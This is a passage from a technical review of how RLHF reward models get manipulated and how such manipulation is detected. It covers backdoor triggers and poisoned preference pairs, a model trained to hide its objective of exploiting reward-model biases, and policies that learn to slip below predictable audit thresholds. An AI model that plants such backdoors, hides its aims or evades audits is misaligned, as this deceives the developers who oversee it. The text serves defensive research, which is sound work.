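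The team also tested conflicts between the two kinds of preference, where one answer matched the user's preferred style and the other matched the user's values. When the prompt didn't specify which mattered more, the models favoured style over values by an average of 33 percentage points. The bias remained when the profile had four statements of each kind, so the length of the values section was not the cause. Without a profile, the models leaned towards secular answers, and five of the six leaned towards longer ones. An instruction therefore competes with preferences the model already has, and an instruction about tone may be more effective than one about substance. Ghate and colleagues did not train a policy against the instructed models, so it is unknown how much the instructions would change a policy's behaviour.

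### Changing what happens inside the network

Another way to edit a reward model is to find the part that responds to an unwanted feature and suppress it while the model scores an answer. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers first apply a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

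Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *SteerRM* to counter formatting bias. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and looked for autoencoder features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version. They switched off the ten strongest of these features and rebuilt the internal state from the remaining features. For comparison, they tried a simpler edit, subtracting the average difference in internal state between formatted and plain answers.

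RM-Bench, the benchmark used to test the edits, has three levels of difficulty. On Easy pairs the correct answer has richer formatting, on Normal pairs both answers have similar formatting, and on Hard pairs the wrong answer has richer formatting. The table gives the accuracy of one Skywork model with 8 billion parameters.

| Version | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
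| Ten features switched off | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |
| Average difference subtracted | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |

Switching off ten features narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard from 42 points to 27, so about two-thirds of the formatting effect remained. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard pairs and fell by 5.1 on Easy ones. The cruder edit overcorrected and made this model prefer plain answers even when they were wrong.

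The same edit can have very different effects on related models. When Sun and colleagues took the ten features from the Skywork model and switched them off in the Tulu 3 reward model, which is built on the same Llama network, Hard accuracy rose by 28 points but Easy accuracy fell by 38. When they switched off ten features chosen for the Tulu model instead, Hard accuracy rose by 10 points and Easy accuracy fell by 6.

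*Preference Instability in Reward Models* applied similar edits to a reward model with a backdoor, a trigger word that reversed the model's ranking on a set of safety pairs. Suppressing the features that the trigger activated restored the correct ranking on 95% of these pairs, and 96% of the pairs that the model ranked correctly without the trigger stayed correct. A learned correction to the score repaired only 21% of the backdoor cases, but it repaired 92% of the cases with misleading stock phrases, compared with 50% for suppression. Calibrating either edit required examples of the manipulation, so a developer would have to know the trigger already.

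*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so developers can change how much a single feature counts toward the score. Fein and colleagues report that an internal correction reduced the older DeBERTa model's preference for long answers and the newer models' preference for short ones, without lowering accuracy.

#### One internal edit followed into trained policies

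Few experiments have edited a reward model's internals and then used the model to train a policy. The studies above measured how reward models rank pairs of responses, but not the size of the score gaps that a policy learns from. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* is an exception, although it trained the policy with DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

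Its method identifies neurons whose activity rises or falls with any of five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type and word overlap with the question. During scoring, it fixes these neurons at their median values so they no longer distinguish one answer from another. In GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, this affected 1.7% of the neurons. The researchers then used the edited model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, and trained Llama and Gemma policies on these pairs. They did the same with the unedited model and with two corrections for length. The table shows averages for the Gemma policy's answers to a standard set of questions.

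| Reward model that chose the pairs | Characters | Exclamation marks | Bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 1,323 | 0.42 | 14.8 |
| Unedited | 1,538 | 0.50 | 21.2 |
| With length penalty | 1,194 | 0.66 | 18.3 |
| With regression correction | 1,446 | 0.62 | 20.0 |
| With neurons fixed | 1,511 | 0.49 | 20.1 |

The length penalty made answers shorter than before DPO and exclamation marks more common. Fixing the neurons avoided both side effects but removed only about an eighth of the added length. With GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge, fixing the neurons raised the Llama policy's win rate from 47.5% to 50.1% and lowered the Gemma policy's from 57.2% to 56.6%. The length penalty lowered both win rates by about seven percentage points.

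With a second, larger reward model, the method fixed fewer than 0.1% of the neurons. The longer answer won 63% of the training pairs with or without the edit, and the Gemma policy's answers averaged 1,611 characters with the edit and 1,612 without it. In this case, the edit's effect on the scores would have been enough to predict the result without any training.

### Forecasting an edit from the scores alone

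In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a quantitative forecast. Under the covariance rule, replacing r_old with r_new alters the expected change in a feature f by

κ · (average over prompts of Cov(f, Δr)).

The response coefficient κ measures how far the policy moves for a given covariance. Early in training, it grows with the learning rate and the number of steps. It would equal 1/β if training reached the optimal policy. The rest of the forecast needs only a sample of the current policy's answers and their scores under both reward models.

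#### The forecast on four answers

Suppose the policy gives four answers to one prompt, and developers score them before and after an edit.

| Answer | Headings | Tokens | Old score | New score | Δr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 400 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| D | 4 | 400 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The average Δr is 0.015, so the four answers differ from it by −0.015, −0.015, −0.005 and +0.035. Their headings differ from the average of 2 by −2, −2, +2 and +2. Multiplying these pairs of numbers and averaging the products gives

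Cov(headings, Δr) = (0.03 + 0.03 − 0.01 + 0.07) / 4 = 0.03.

The same calculation for length gives

Cov(tokens, Δr) = (1.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 + 3.5) / 4 = 1.0.

In the experiments below, κ was 47 for headings and 49 for length after 200 steps. With those values, the edit would add about 1.4 headings and 49 tokens to the average answer.

A forecast based on the average reward change per feature would miss the extra length. Suppose that deleting the headings from C and D turns them into answers like A and B, which gained nothing from the edit. The edit therefore raised the reward for four headings by 0.01 in C and 0.05 in D, an average of 0.0075 per heading. To predict the change in headings, the forecast multiplies this average by the variance of headings, which is 4, and gets 0.03, the same as before. For length, it multiplies the average by the covariance of headings and length, which is zero because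 long and short answers have equally many headings. It therefore predicts no change in length, even though the long answer with headings gained most and training will favour it. The forecast has no separate reward change for length that could correct this error.

#### Planting known changes

To test the forecast, Wang and colleagues needed edits whose purpose they knew. They used the small Qwen policy and the Qwen reward model from *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, and changed how much the reward model rewards four features: headings and bold type, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of outside resources.

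They first made about 600 pairs per feature by deleting one of these features from each answer. They added the 3,000 pairs from the reward model's original training and, to keep the value of ordinary content stable, 600 pairs in which they had deleted a random sentence. Every new reward model trained on the same 5,997 pairs, and only the labels differed.

The labels were soft, meaning that each was a probability rather than a choice of winner. If the original reward model scores an answer 0.5 points above its version without headings, the unchanged label is σ(0.5), or 62%. To raise the reward for headings by 4 points, the team changed this to σ(4.5), or 98.9%. To lower it by 4 points, they used σ(−3.5), or 2.9%. They also retrained a control reward model in the same way but with unchanged labels on every pair, so comparing the others with it removes the effect of retraining itself.

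Four features, each with a high and a low setting, allow 16 combinations. The team built eight models, chosen so that each feature is high in four and low in four, and each pair of features has every combination of settings equally often. This fractional factorial design separates the effects of the features with half the models, but it cannot distinguish some joint effects, such as the effect of headings with list markers from the effect of summaries with resource lists.

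The retrained reward models mostly rewarded features as intended. On the policies' own answers, 15 of the 16 intended changes in the reward for headings and list markers were in the right direction and clearly larger than the unintended changes for other features. The reward for ordinary content also shifted somewhat, despite the pairs meant to prevent this.

The team started with six policies trained for 600 steps with different random seeds, and trained each for 50 more steps against the control model. From each resulting policy, they ran 200 steps of training against each of the nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs. Before the first of these runs, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every policy, computed all the forecasts and wrote down how they would judge them. The 54 runs took 770 GPU-hours, while all the sampling, scoring and reward-model training in the project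 took under 100.

#### Results for formatting and length

In two of the eight edits, answers grew until many hit the length limit: 48% when headings were made less valuable and 30% when summaries were made more valuable. A rule set in advance excluded both edits from the main analysis. The other six gave 24 forecasts for the four features with reward values, and 20 of these forecasts had the same sign for all six starting policies. Of those 20, 18 were correct at steps 20 to 30, and all were correct by the end of training.

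To measure how well the forecasts matched the size of the changes, Wang and colleagues used

explained share = 1 − (sum of squared errors / sum of squared observed changes).

| Feature | Forecast from covariance | Forecast from prices |
|---|---|---|
| Headings and bold type | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

The forecast based on feature values also got all 20 directions right, and it was more accurate than the covariance forecast for headings. It was less accurate overall mostly because of length, for the reason given in the four-answer example. Adding the shift in the value of content as a variable raised it to 73% and left the covariance forecast at 82%. Including more features can therefore close much of the gap, but the covariance forecast doesn't require a list of features.

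The 82% is only partly a forecast, because the team fixed the pattern of changes before training but fitted κ afterwards to the same runs. Using one κ for all three features also gave 82%, so the fitting contributed little to that figure.

A stricter test reused the fitted values to predict the effects of new edits. Training continued from three of the policies, against either the original reward model or one of three real replacements. Two were Qwen models trained on more pairs than the original (20,000 and 80,000), and the third was a Llama model trained on 20,000. The covariance forecast correctly predicted the direction of all seven consistent changes and explained 66% of the changes overall. With κ refitted to these runs, it explained 77% and the price forecast 30%. The largest error was under the Llama model, where headings increased by 3.5 times the predicted amount. Formatting and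 length rose under all three replacements, so even a reward model trained on far more data can push a policy towards longer, more heavily formatted answers.

The forecast also held when the team repeated the planted edits on three policies with GRPO. It correctly predicted all 22 consistent directions and explained 75% of the changes.

#### Why the forecast of unmatched reward expires

Developers usually want to know whether an edit will improve quality, which heading counts don't measure. The same formula can help predict this if f is the unmatched reward, here the original reward model's score minus the gold reward. The next table shows the six planted edits, with changes relative to the control measured in standard deviations. The forecast column gives the covariance before multiplying by κ, so only the signs and order of its values matter.

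| Headings | List markers | Summaries | Forecast | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | Higher | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| Higher | Lower | Lower | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Higher | Higher | Lower | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 |
| Lower | Lower | Lower | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 |
| Lower | Higher | Lower | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 |

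At steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the edits matched the observed ranking except that the top two were swapped, giving a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77, and the edit in the last row, which looked best at first, had produced the most unmatched reward. A short trial run would have misled developers just as badly, because the observed ranking reversed between the two periods.

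The original reward model's scores had barely changed, and almost all of the late change came from a fall in gold reward, which ended below the control's under all six edits. The reversal also appeared under GRPO (0.89 early and −0.83 late) and in a repeat that equalised the spread of rewards. These correlations are based on only six edits, but the late correlation was negative for each starting policy.

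The real replacements showed no such reversal. As forecast, unmatched reward fell and gold reward rose under all three. The forecast also ranked the three replacements correctly, and their order stayed the same through step 200. By that step, unmatched reward had fallen by 0.38 standard deviations and gold reward had risen by 0.27 under the Qwen model trained on 80,000 pairs.

Wang and colleagues also applied the formula to 13 earlier changes to the reward, including four length penalties, using the lower of two models' scores, and random audits by a stronger judge. The predicted ranking of the changes by their effect on unmatched reward correlated with the actual ranking at 0.91 to 0.99, although the researchers already knew the outcomes. For gold reward, the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.51. An edit can therefore reliably reduce unmatched reward without improving quality by a comparable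 amount.

#### Price cuts and distance

The forecast errors late in training seem to depend on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Policies moved furthest after edits that reduced the reward for headings, and by the end their use of headings had fallen by two to three times the forecast amount. When edits raised the reward, the change in heading use was 0.5 to 0.95 times the forecast.

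A follow-up with 27 runs compared equal cuts and increases in the reward for formatting. Policies again moved further after the cut, but the clear overshoot appeared only with the strongest KL penalty (β = 0.02), and gold reward did not consistently fall as the distance grew. The team recalculated the covariance from the policies' answers at step 400. After the cut, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled at β = 0.02 but reversed at β = 0.005, for reasons the researchers don't know. A covariance computed at the start describes only the policy's initial answers, which change during training. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the KL divergence and recalculating the covariance at a checkpoint.

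All the policies in this study started from one 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the main runs lasted 200 steps. The planted edits covered only features that a program can detect and delete. The two excluded edits show that a large change can move a policy too far for a first-order forecast to apply. Nobody has yet shown that κ fitted on one training setup works on another, so a new team could predict the direction of an edit's effect but would need a past edit of its own to predict the size.

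#### The same calculation for a malicious edit

The formula doesn't depend on why the scores changed. Wang and colleagues describe the score changes they planted as a controlled form of poisoning, and an attacker who poisons the preference data also changes the scores by some Δr. A developer who has the reward model from before and after a suspicious change could, for example, compute the covariance of Δr with mentions of a brand and estimate how much more common those mentions would become. An attacker with the same access could use the estimate to choose how strong a change to make.

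Both would need sampled answers that contain the feature and prompts on which the edit acts. If a backdoor's trigger is missing from the prompts, the two models' scores may match on every sampled answer, and the forecast will be no change.

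## Detecting and limiting manipulation

Developers can look for manipulation in the preference data, the reward model, the training run or the finished policy. Checking the data can catch a bad label before any model learns from it, but it can't catch an unwanted preference that a model learns from honest labels. Testing the finished policy can reveal the effects of either problem, but by then the developer has paid for the training and may have to repeat it.

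### Checking the preference data

#### Records, prompts and labels

A developer who records the source of every prompt, answer and label can retrain the reward model without one contributor's pairs and compare the two models' scores. In the earlier counting example, an attacker added 100 pairs to a dataset of 10,000 to promote a brand. Removing those pairs lowers the value of a brand mention from +0.85 to −2.2, so the scores of answers that mention the brand would change by far the most. This method takes one extra training run per contributor. It doesn't detect an attacker who spreads the pairs across many accounts, or a training platform that flips labels after the user has handed over the data.

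Having different people write the prompts and label the answers helps defend against the backdoor that Rando and Tramèr studied, in which one annotator does both. Suppose 5% of the people at each task are dishonest and work together. If one person does both tasks, 5% of pairs contain the trigger and a reversed label, about the share that planted the backdoor in a policy. If the developer instead assigns labellers at random, only 0.25% of pairs contain both, and honest labels outnumber reversed ones 19 to 1 among prompts with the trigger. The attackers would have to make up about half of the labellers to overcome that majority. Random assignment does not stop attacks such as RankPoison, which need only labels.

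Collecting several labels for each pair is a weaker defence against manipulation than it seems, because honest labellers often disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, this would mean that each labeller picks the more popular answer 84% of the time. If 5% of labellers instead always picked the less popular answer, they would raise the share of wrong labels by 4.2 percentage points with one label per pair, and by 3.8 points with a majority vote of three. The vote helps so little because a dishonest labeller needs only one honest labeller to make a mistake for the wrong answer to win.

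Duplicate labels are more useful for finding dishonest labellers. Someone who reverses every label agrees with honest colleagues on 16% of pairs instead of 73%, which a developer would notice within a few dozen labels. A labeller who reverses one label in 20 is harder to detect, because they still agree on 69.8%. Even after 1,000 duplicated labels, that rate is only about two standard errors below the honest average, and about one in 40 honest labellers would score as low by chance.

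#### Unusual pairs

Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that their poisoned pairs are hard to detect from how closely the poisoned answers resemble, in wording and meaning, the preferred answers they imitate. They did not test this with a detector. Some of their other measurements show differences that might help detection. In HH-RLHF, the poisoned answer was longer than the original in 77% of cases. Word frequencies also differed more between the poisoned and preferred answers (a KL divergence of 0.27) than between the rejected and preferred answers (0.15).

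Differences like these are too small to show that a single pair was manipulated, but they might reveal a manipulated batch from one contributor. Even counting names could help, since the chosen answer mentioned the same target in 1,500 of the 2,000 pairs added to HH-RLHF. An attacker could respond by adding fewer pairs or by rewarding something harder to count than a name.

Filtering by keyword also removes good data unless someone reads the matches. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data for words for creatures, most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

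#### Separate data for the reward model and the policy

Best-of-Venom's attack used the same poisoned answers to fine-tune the policy and to train the reward model. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest taking the two datasets from different sources, so that an attacker who can poison one cannot automatically poison the other. In their experiments, attacks generally succeeded only if the reward model preferred the poisoned answer to the original in at least 82.8% of test pairs. In the one exception, the rate was 71.4%, and the mention the attacker wanted still appeared in 11.2% of top-ranked answers. Clean reward models averaged well below 82.8%.

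To approximate separate data, the team had clean reward models choose among answers from the poisoned policies. After supervised fine-tuning and after the first round of best-of-n training, the clean models selected few answers with the mention the attacker wanted, even though the policies had written some. The clean models selected such answers often only once most of a policy's answers contained the mention. The team did not continue training on these selections, so the result supports separating the data but does not show how well this would work over a full training run.

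Alignment tampering works even when every label is honest, so separate sources don't prevent it. Mixing in a large amount of ordinary data doesn't prevent it either. Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs in which only the chosen answer was biased into data from HH-RLHF, at shares of 0%, 3% and 5%. Amplification of the bias emerged at 5%, where best-of-n selection spread it about as much as with the original dataset.

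### Testing the reward model

#### Why held-out accuracy misses a planted preference

As the counting example showed, a preference about something rare changes few rankings, so it barely affects accuracy on held-out pairs. Backdoors are even harder to detect this way, because a backdoor can't affect any pair in a test set that lacks its trigger.

The poisoned model can score higher on accuracy than an honest one if the test pairs come from the same contaminated collection. In the brand example, the poisoned dataset has 150 pairs in which one answer mentions the brand, and that answer is labelled as better in 105 of them. On held-out pairs with the same mix, a model that rewards the mention gets 105 of these right, while a model with the honest preference gets 45. A developer choosing by accuracy would pick the poisoned model, which scores 0.6 percentage points higher overall.

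#### Deletion and replacement

A deletion test can expose a planted preference no matter how rare the feature is in the test data, but the developer first has to think of the feature. To find candidate features, Wang and colleagues looked for pairs of answers to the same prompt with nearly equal gold reward but very different proxy reward. A Gemma 4 model described how the two answers differed in 228 such pairs, and the team grouped the descriptions into 25 categories. Five categories, including disclaimers and lists of outside resources, appeared mainly in the answers that the proxy overrated. This procedure can reveal a planted preference that nobody suspected if the sampled answers contain the feature and the gold reward doesn't share the preference.

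One test is not enough, because the policy keeps changing during training. In one run, formatting accounted for −20% of the unmatched gain at step 100, meaning that it raised the gold reward more than the proxy reward. By step 600, it accounted for 35%.

If deletion would leave a broken sentence, a developer can replace the feature instead. Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each target name with a similar one, such as Pepsi in place of Coca Cola. The share of pairs in which the poisoned models preferred the poisoned answer to the original fell from 87.8% to 63.8% on HH-RLHF and from 89.8% to 75.4% on SHP. The models had therefore learned to reward the particular name, but part of the preference carried over to its competitor. A test with a few well-known brands might therefore detect an attack that promotes another brand in the same market.

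#### Scans for extreme scores and hidden triggers

Christian and colleagues compared reward models' values by scoring every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer. This search can also reveal a planted bonus without auditors having to guess beforehand what it favors. If a brand name alone earns a bonus, it should rank unusually high among the answers. The search misses bonuses that depend on a whole sentence, such as one for praising the brand.

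Searches over longer text can raise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues found meaningless texts that two public reward models with no known poisoning scored higher than GPT-5's answers, so an absurdly high score is poor evidence of an attack. Comparing the suspect model with a reward model trained without the suspicious data would be more informative.

A developer could also search for backdoor triggers by adding candidate tokens to prompts and checking whether the reward model's accuracy drops. Llama 2, the basis of Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Testing each one on 200 safety pairs would take 12.8 million scores, about 42 times as many as one of the small training runs described earlier. When 0.5% of the data was poisoned, the trigger lowered accuracy by 32 points. On 200 pairs, that is about seven standard errors, enough to stand out among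 32,000 candidates. But there are about a billion possible two-token triggers, and a trigger that affects only length wouldn't lower accuracy on safety pairs.

#### Detectors inside the network

A sparse autoencoder can sometimes reveal manipulation that is hard to detect in a reward model's raw internal state. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes small classifiers trained to recognise pairs whose ranking had been reversed by rewording the answers, adding stock phrases or inserting a trigger. One of the reward models was Rando and Tramèr's, with 10% of its training data poisoned. On safety pairs, a classifier using the raw internal state recognised the trigger's effect with 54% accuracy, close to guessing, while one using autoencoder features reached 93%.

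A classifier with 93% accuracy still produces many false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 pairs contain the trigger, and that the classifier makes mistakes equally often on both kinds of pair. It would flag about 460 of the 500 and about 7,300 ordinary pairs, so only 6% of the flagged pairs would be manipulated. But a word that appears in 460 of the flagged pairs and almost nowhere else would be easy to find. In the examples shown in the paper, the autoencoder features also pointed to the trigger word.

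Like the corrections described earlier, each classifier needs examples of the manipulation it is meant to find. The corrections can also make a reward model less accurate. Suppressing the suspicious features in the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model lowered its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83% to below 60%, although the learned correction left its accuracy almost unchanged.

#### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

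Some training methods assume from the start that part of the data is wrong. Suppose that noise flips each label with probability ε, whatever the pair contains. If a share p of people truly prefer answer A, the data will show

observed share = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

If 20% of preference labels are flipped at random (ε = 20%) and 74% of the observed labels favor one response, the true share is 90%. With enough data, a loss that includes this correction will produce the same reward model as clean labels would. The guarantee holds only if the flips are random and ε is known.

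An attacker chooses which labels to flip. In the earlier example, flipping 0.3% of the labels raised the brand's share of wins from 10% to 70%, because every flip concerned the brand. Correcting for random flips at a rate of 0.3% changes the 70% to 70.1%, which makes the planted preference slightly stronger.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, also object that robust methods for fixed datasets assume noise rather than labels designed to mislead. They propose a defence for online training, where the algorithm requests comparisons as it learns. They assume an attacker who intercepts the answers but can falsify only a limited number. The algorithm compares each new behaviour with a fixed reference many times and averages the results. If the attacker can falsify 10 results in 100, a behaviour that wins 73% of comparisons may appear to win 63%, which lowers its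 estimated score from 1 to 0.53. The defence raises the estimates according to how many answers the attacker can falsify, so the algorithm keeps trying behaviour that the attacker has made look bad.

Yang and colleagues prove that this algorithm is robust to any attacker who stays within the budget, and support the proof with simulations. The guarantee requires that the developer know the budget and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model or a similar rule. Neither condition is certain when feedback comes from the public, because anyone can open more accounts.

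### Auditing answers during training

A stronger evaluator may be too expensive to score every answer, but it can check some of them. Wang and colleagues tested this with their Qwen policy and Qwen reward model. An unaudited answer earned the usual proxy reward. An audited answer earned

gold reward − F · max(0, proxy reward − gold reward − τ),

where F sets the size of the fine and τ is a tolerance that 10% of the supervised model's answers exceeded. Suppose that an answer has a proxy reward of 2.0 and a gold reward of 0.8, and that τ is 0.7. It exceeds the tolerance by 0.5. With F = 5 the fine is 2.5, and the audited answer earns −1.7. With F = 50 the fine is 25, and it earns −24.2. If the auditor checks 20% of answers in the first case and 2% in the second, the expected fine is 0.5 in both.

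The researchers used this to compare frequent small penalties with rare large ones. They trained each policy for 600 steps, and two Gemma 4 models then compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of the supervised model.

| Training condition | Answers audited | F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Random audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random audits | 5% | 20 | about 70.8% |
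| Random audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Random audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Length penalty | 0% | – | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two reward models | 0% | – | 61.4% |

At the same expected fine, raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% increased the win rate by an estimated 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare audits cut the unmatched share from 41% to 20%, but judges saw little improvement in quality. A developer who tracked only the unmatched share would therefore have overestimated the benefit of rare audits.

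This is partly because RLOO learns from groups of answers. With eight answers per prompt, a 2% audit rate leaves 85% of groups with no audited answer, while a 20% rate leaves only 17%. The rare fines at the lower rate are so large that they dominate the updates in which they occur. The most heavily fined answer fell 28.7 points below the rest of its group at the 2% rate, compared with 7.5 points at the 20% rate.

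Audits also bring gold reward into training, which could improve the policy even without fines. At a 5% audit rate, replacing the proxy reward with the gold reward raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and adding fines brought the total gain to about 4.2 points. Most of the gain seems to have come from the fines.

#### Random and targeted audits

The targeted audits checked answers that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than a Llama reward model did. The team set the threshold to select 5% of the supervised model's answers, but the two reward models' scores diverged further as the policy changed, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%. Targeted and random audits improved the win rate by about the same amount, between 0.26 and 0.28 points per thousand audits.

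A policy can learn to avoid audits that follow a predictable rule. Under targeted audits, 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so this is only weak evidence of avoidance. The audit rate rose, so the policy did not escape the audits on a large scale.

#### What the auditor has to know

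The penalty depends on the gap between the proxy and gold rewards, so an auditor can only penalize a preference that it doesn't share with the proxy. If a poisoned dataset had taught both models to add a point for a brand mention, mentioning the brand wouldn't change the gap, and the policy wouldn't be penalized for it. In the experiment, the auditor was the gold reward, which gives lower scores to answers that follow a user's wrong suggestion. The proxy largely misses this fault. An auditor for factual claims would need a way to check them, such as search results or a reference answer.

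None of the reward models in these experiments had been poisoned, so we can only infer how well audits would work against an attack. For a backdoor, that would depend on how often the audited prompts contain the trigger. If the trigger appears in 0.5% of the prompts in a run of 307,200 answers, a 2% audit rate would check about 31 of the affected answers and a 20% rate about 307. If no training prompt contains the trigger, even auditing every answer would not reveal the backdoor.

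Audits train the policy on the gold reward, so that reward is no longer an independent measure. Wang and colleagues therefore relied on judges from another model family for the final comparison.

### Why limiting alignment tampering costs quality

Hahm and colleagues tried several existing remedies, including three alternative reward models, on the policy whose good answers contained the word "AI". InfoRM is designed to discard information that doesn't help predict the labels, RRM adds artificial pairs to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, and WARM averages the weights of several reward models. The table shows the highest bias rate under PPO and each policy's win rate against the original policy, where 50% would mean no improvement.

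| Reward model | Answers containing "AI" | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | over 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

Reweighting this policy's answers lowers the bias and the win rate together because almost all of its good answers contain the word. The word also helps predict the labels, so a method that discards uninformative features is unlikely to discard it. Under best-of-n, all three reward models spread the bias in nearly the same way.

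Collecting new comparisons on the trained policy did not solve the problem either. The researchers repeated the process for five rounds, with 2,560 new prompts each time. The bias grew as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, nearly all the new pairs had the word in both answers, so the reward model no longer learned from them to prefer it. But the win rate also rose more slowly in the fifth round.

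Adding good answers that lack the bias, for example from a different model, would probably let labellers prefer quality without also preferring the word. The researchers did not test this. It would be most practical when the developer has already identified the bias.

One test for such a bias sampled 512 answers to each of 200 prompts and checked whether the model's internal representations fell into two groups that differed in reward. It flagged 50 prompts for the altered policy and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", the actual trigger. The test was weak at detecting individual prompts, with a false positive rate of 56%. It also relies on a sharp division between good biased answers and bad unbiased ones, which a naturally occurring correlation might not produce.

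### Investigating the finished model

Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed reward-model biases and to conceal that aim, then gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with it, without telling them about its training. Three teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would, and did not find it.

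The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out hidden behaviour, and searches of the training data. The data was unusually helpful because it included documents that described the biases in plain language. Poisoned preference pairs contain no such descriptions, so a search would show only that certain kinds of answers tended to win. The game also had just four teams and one model, so the value of access can't be separated from differences in the teams' skill or luck.

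An investigator who can only send prompts has a better chance of finding a planted behaviour if it shows up in ordinary answers, as the brand mentions in Best-of-Venom did. A backdoor is much harder to find this way because the investigator has to guess the trigger.

### What OpenAI changed after its reward failures

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI announced six changes, all to testing, release decisions and communication. The company said it would add sycophancy tests, allow behaviour problems to block a release, and give more weight to experts who try out a model by hand. It also planned to let volunteers test some versions early and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. None of the changes would limit how strongly users' clicks can influence training or check who supplies them, and an attack through user feedback would exploit both weaknesses.

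The later problem with goblins is some evidence of how well such testing works. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, but by then it was too late to change the training.

OpenAI says the investigation also produced new tools for auditing its models' behaviour and fixing problems at their source. It quickly found the responsible reward by comparing training answers with and without creature words, but someone first had to choose the words. They were in the original check only because a safety researcher had come across a few goblins and gremlins and asked for them to be included.
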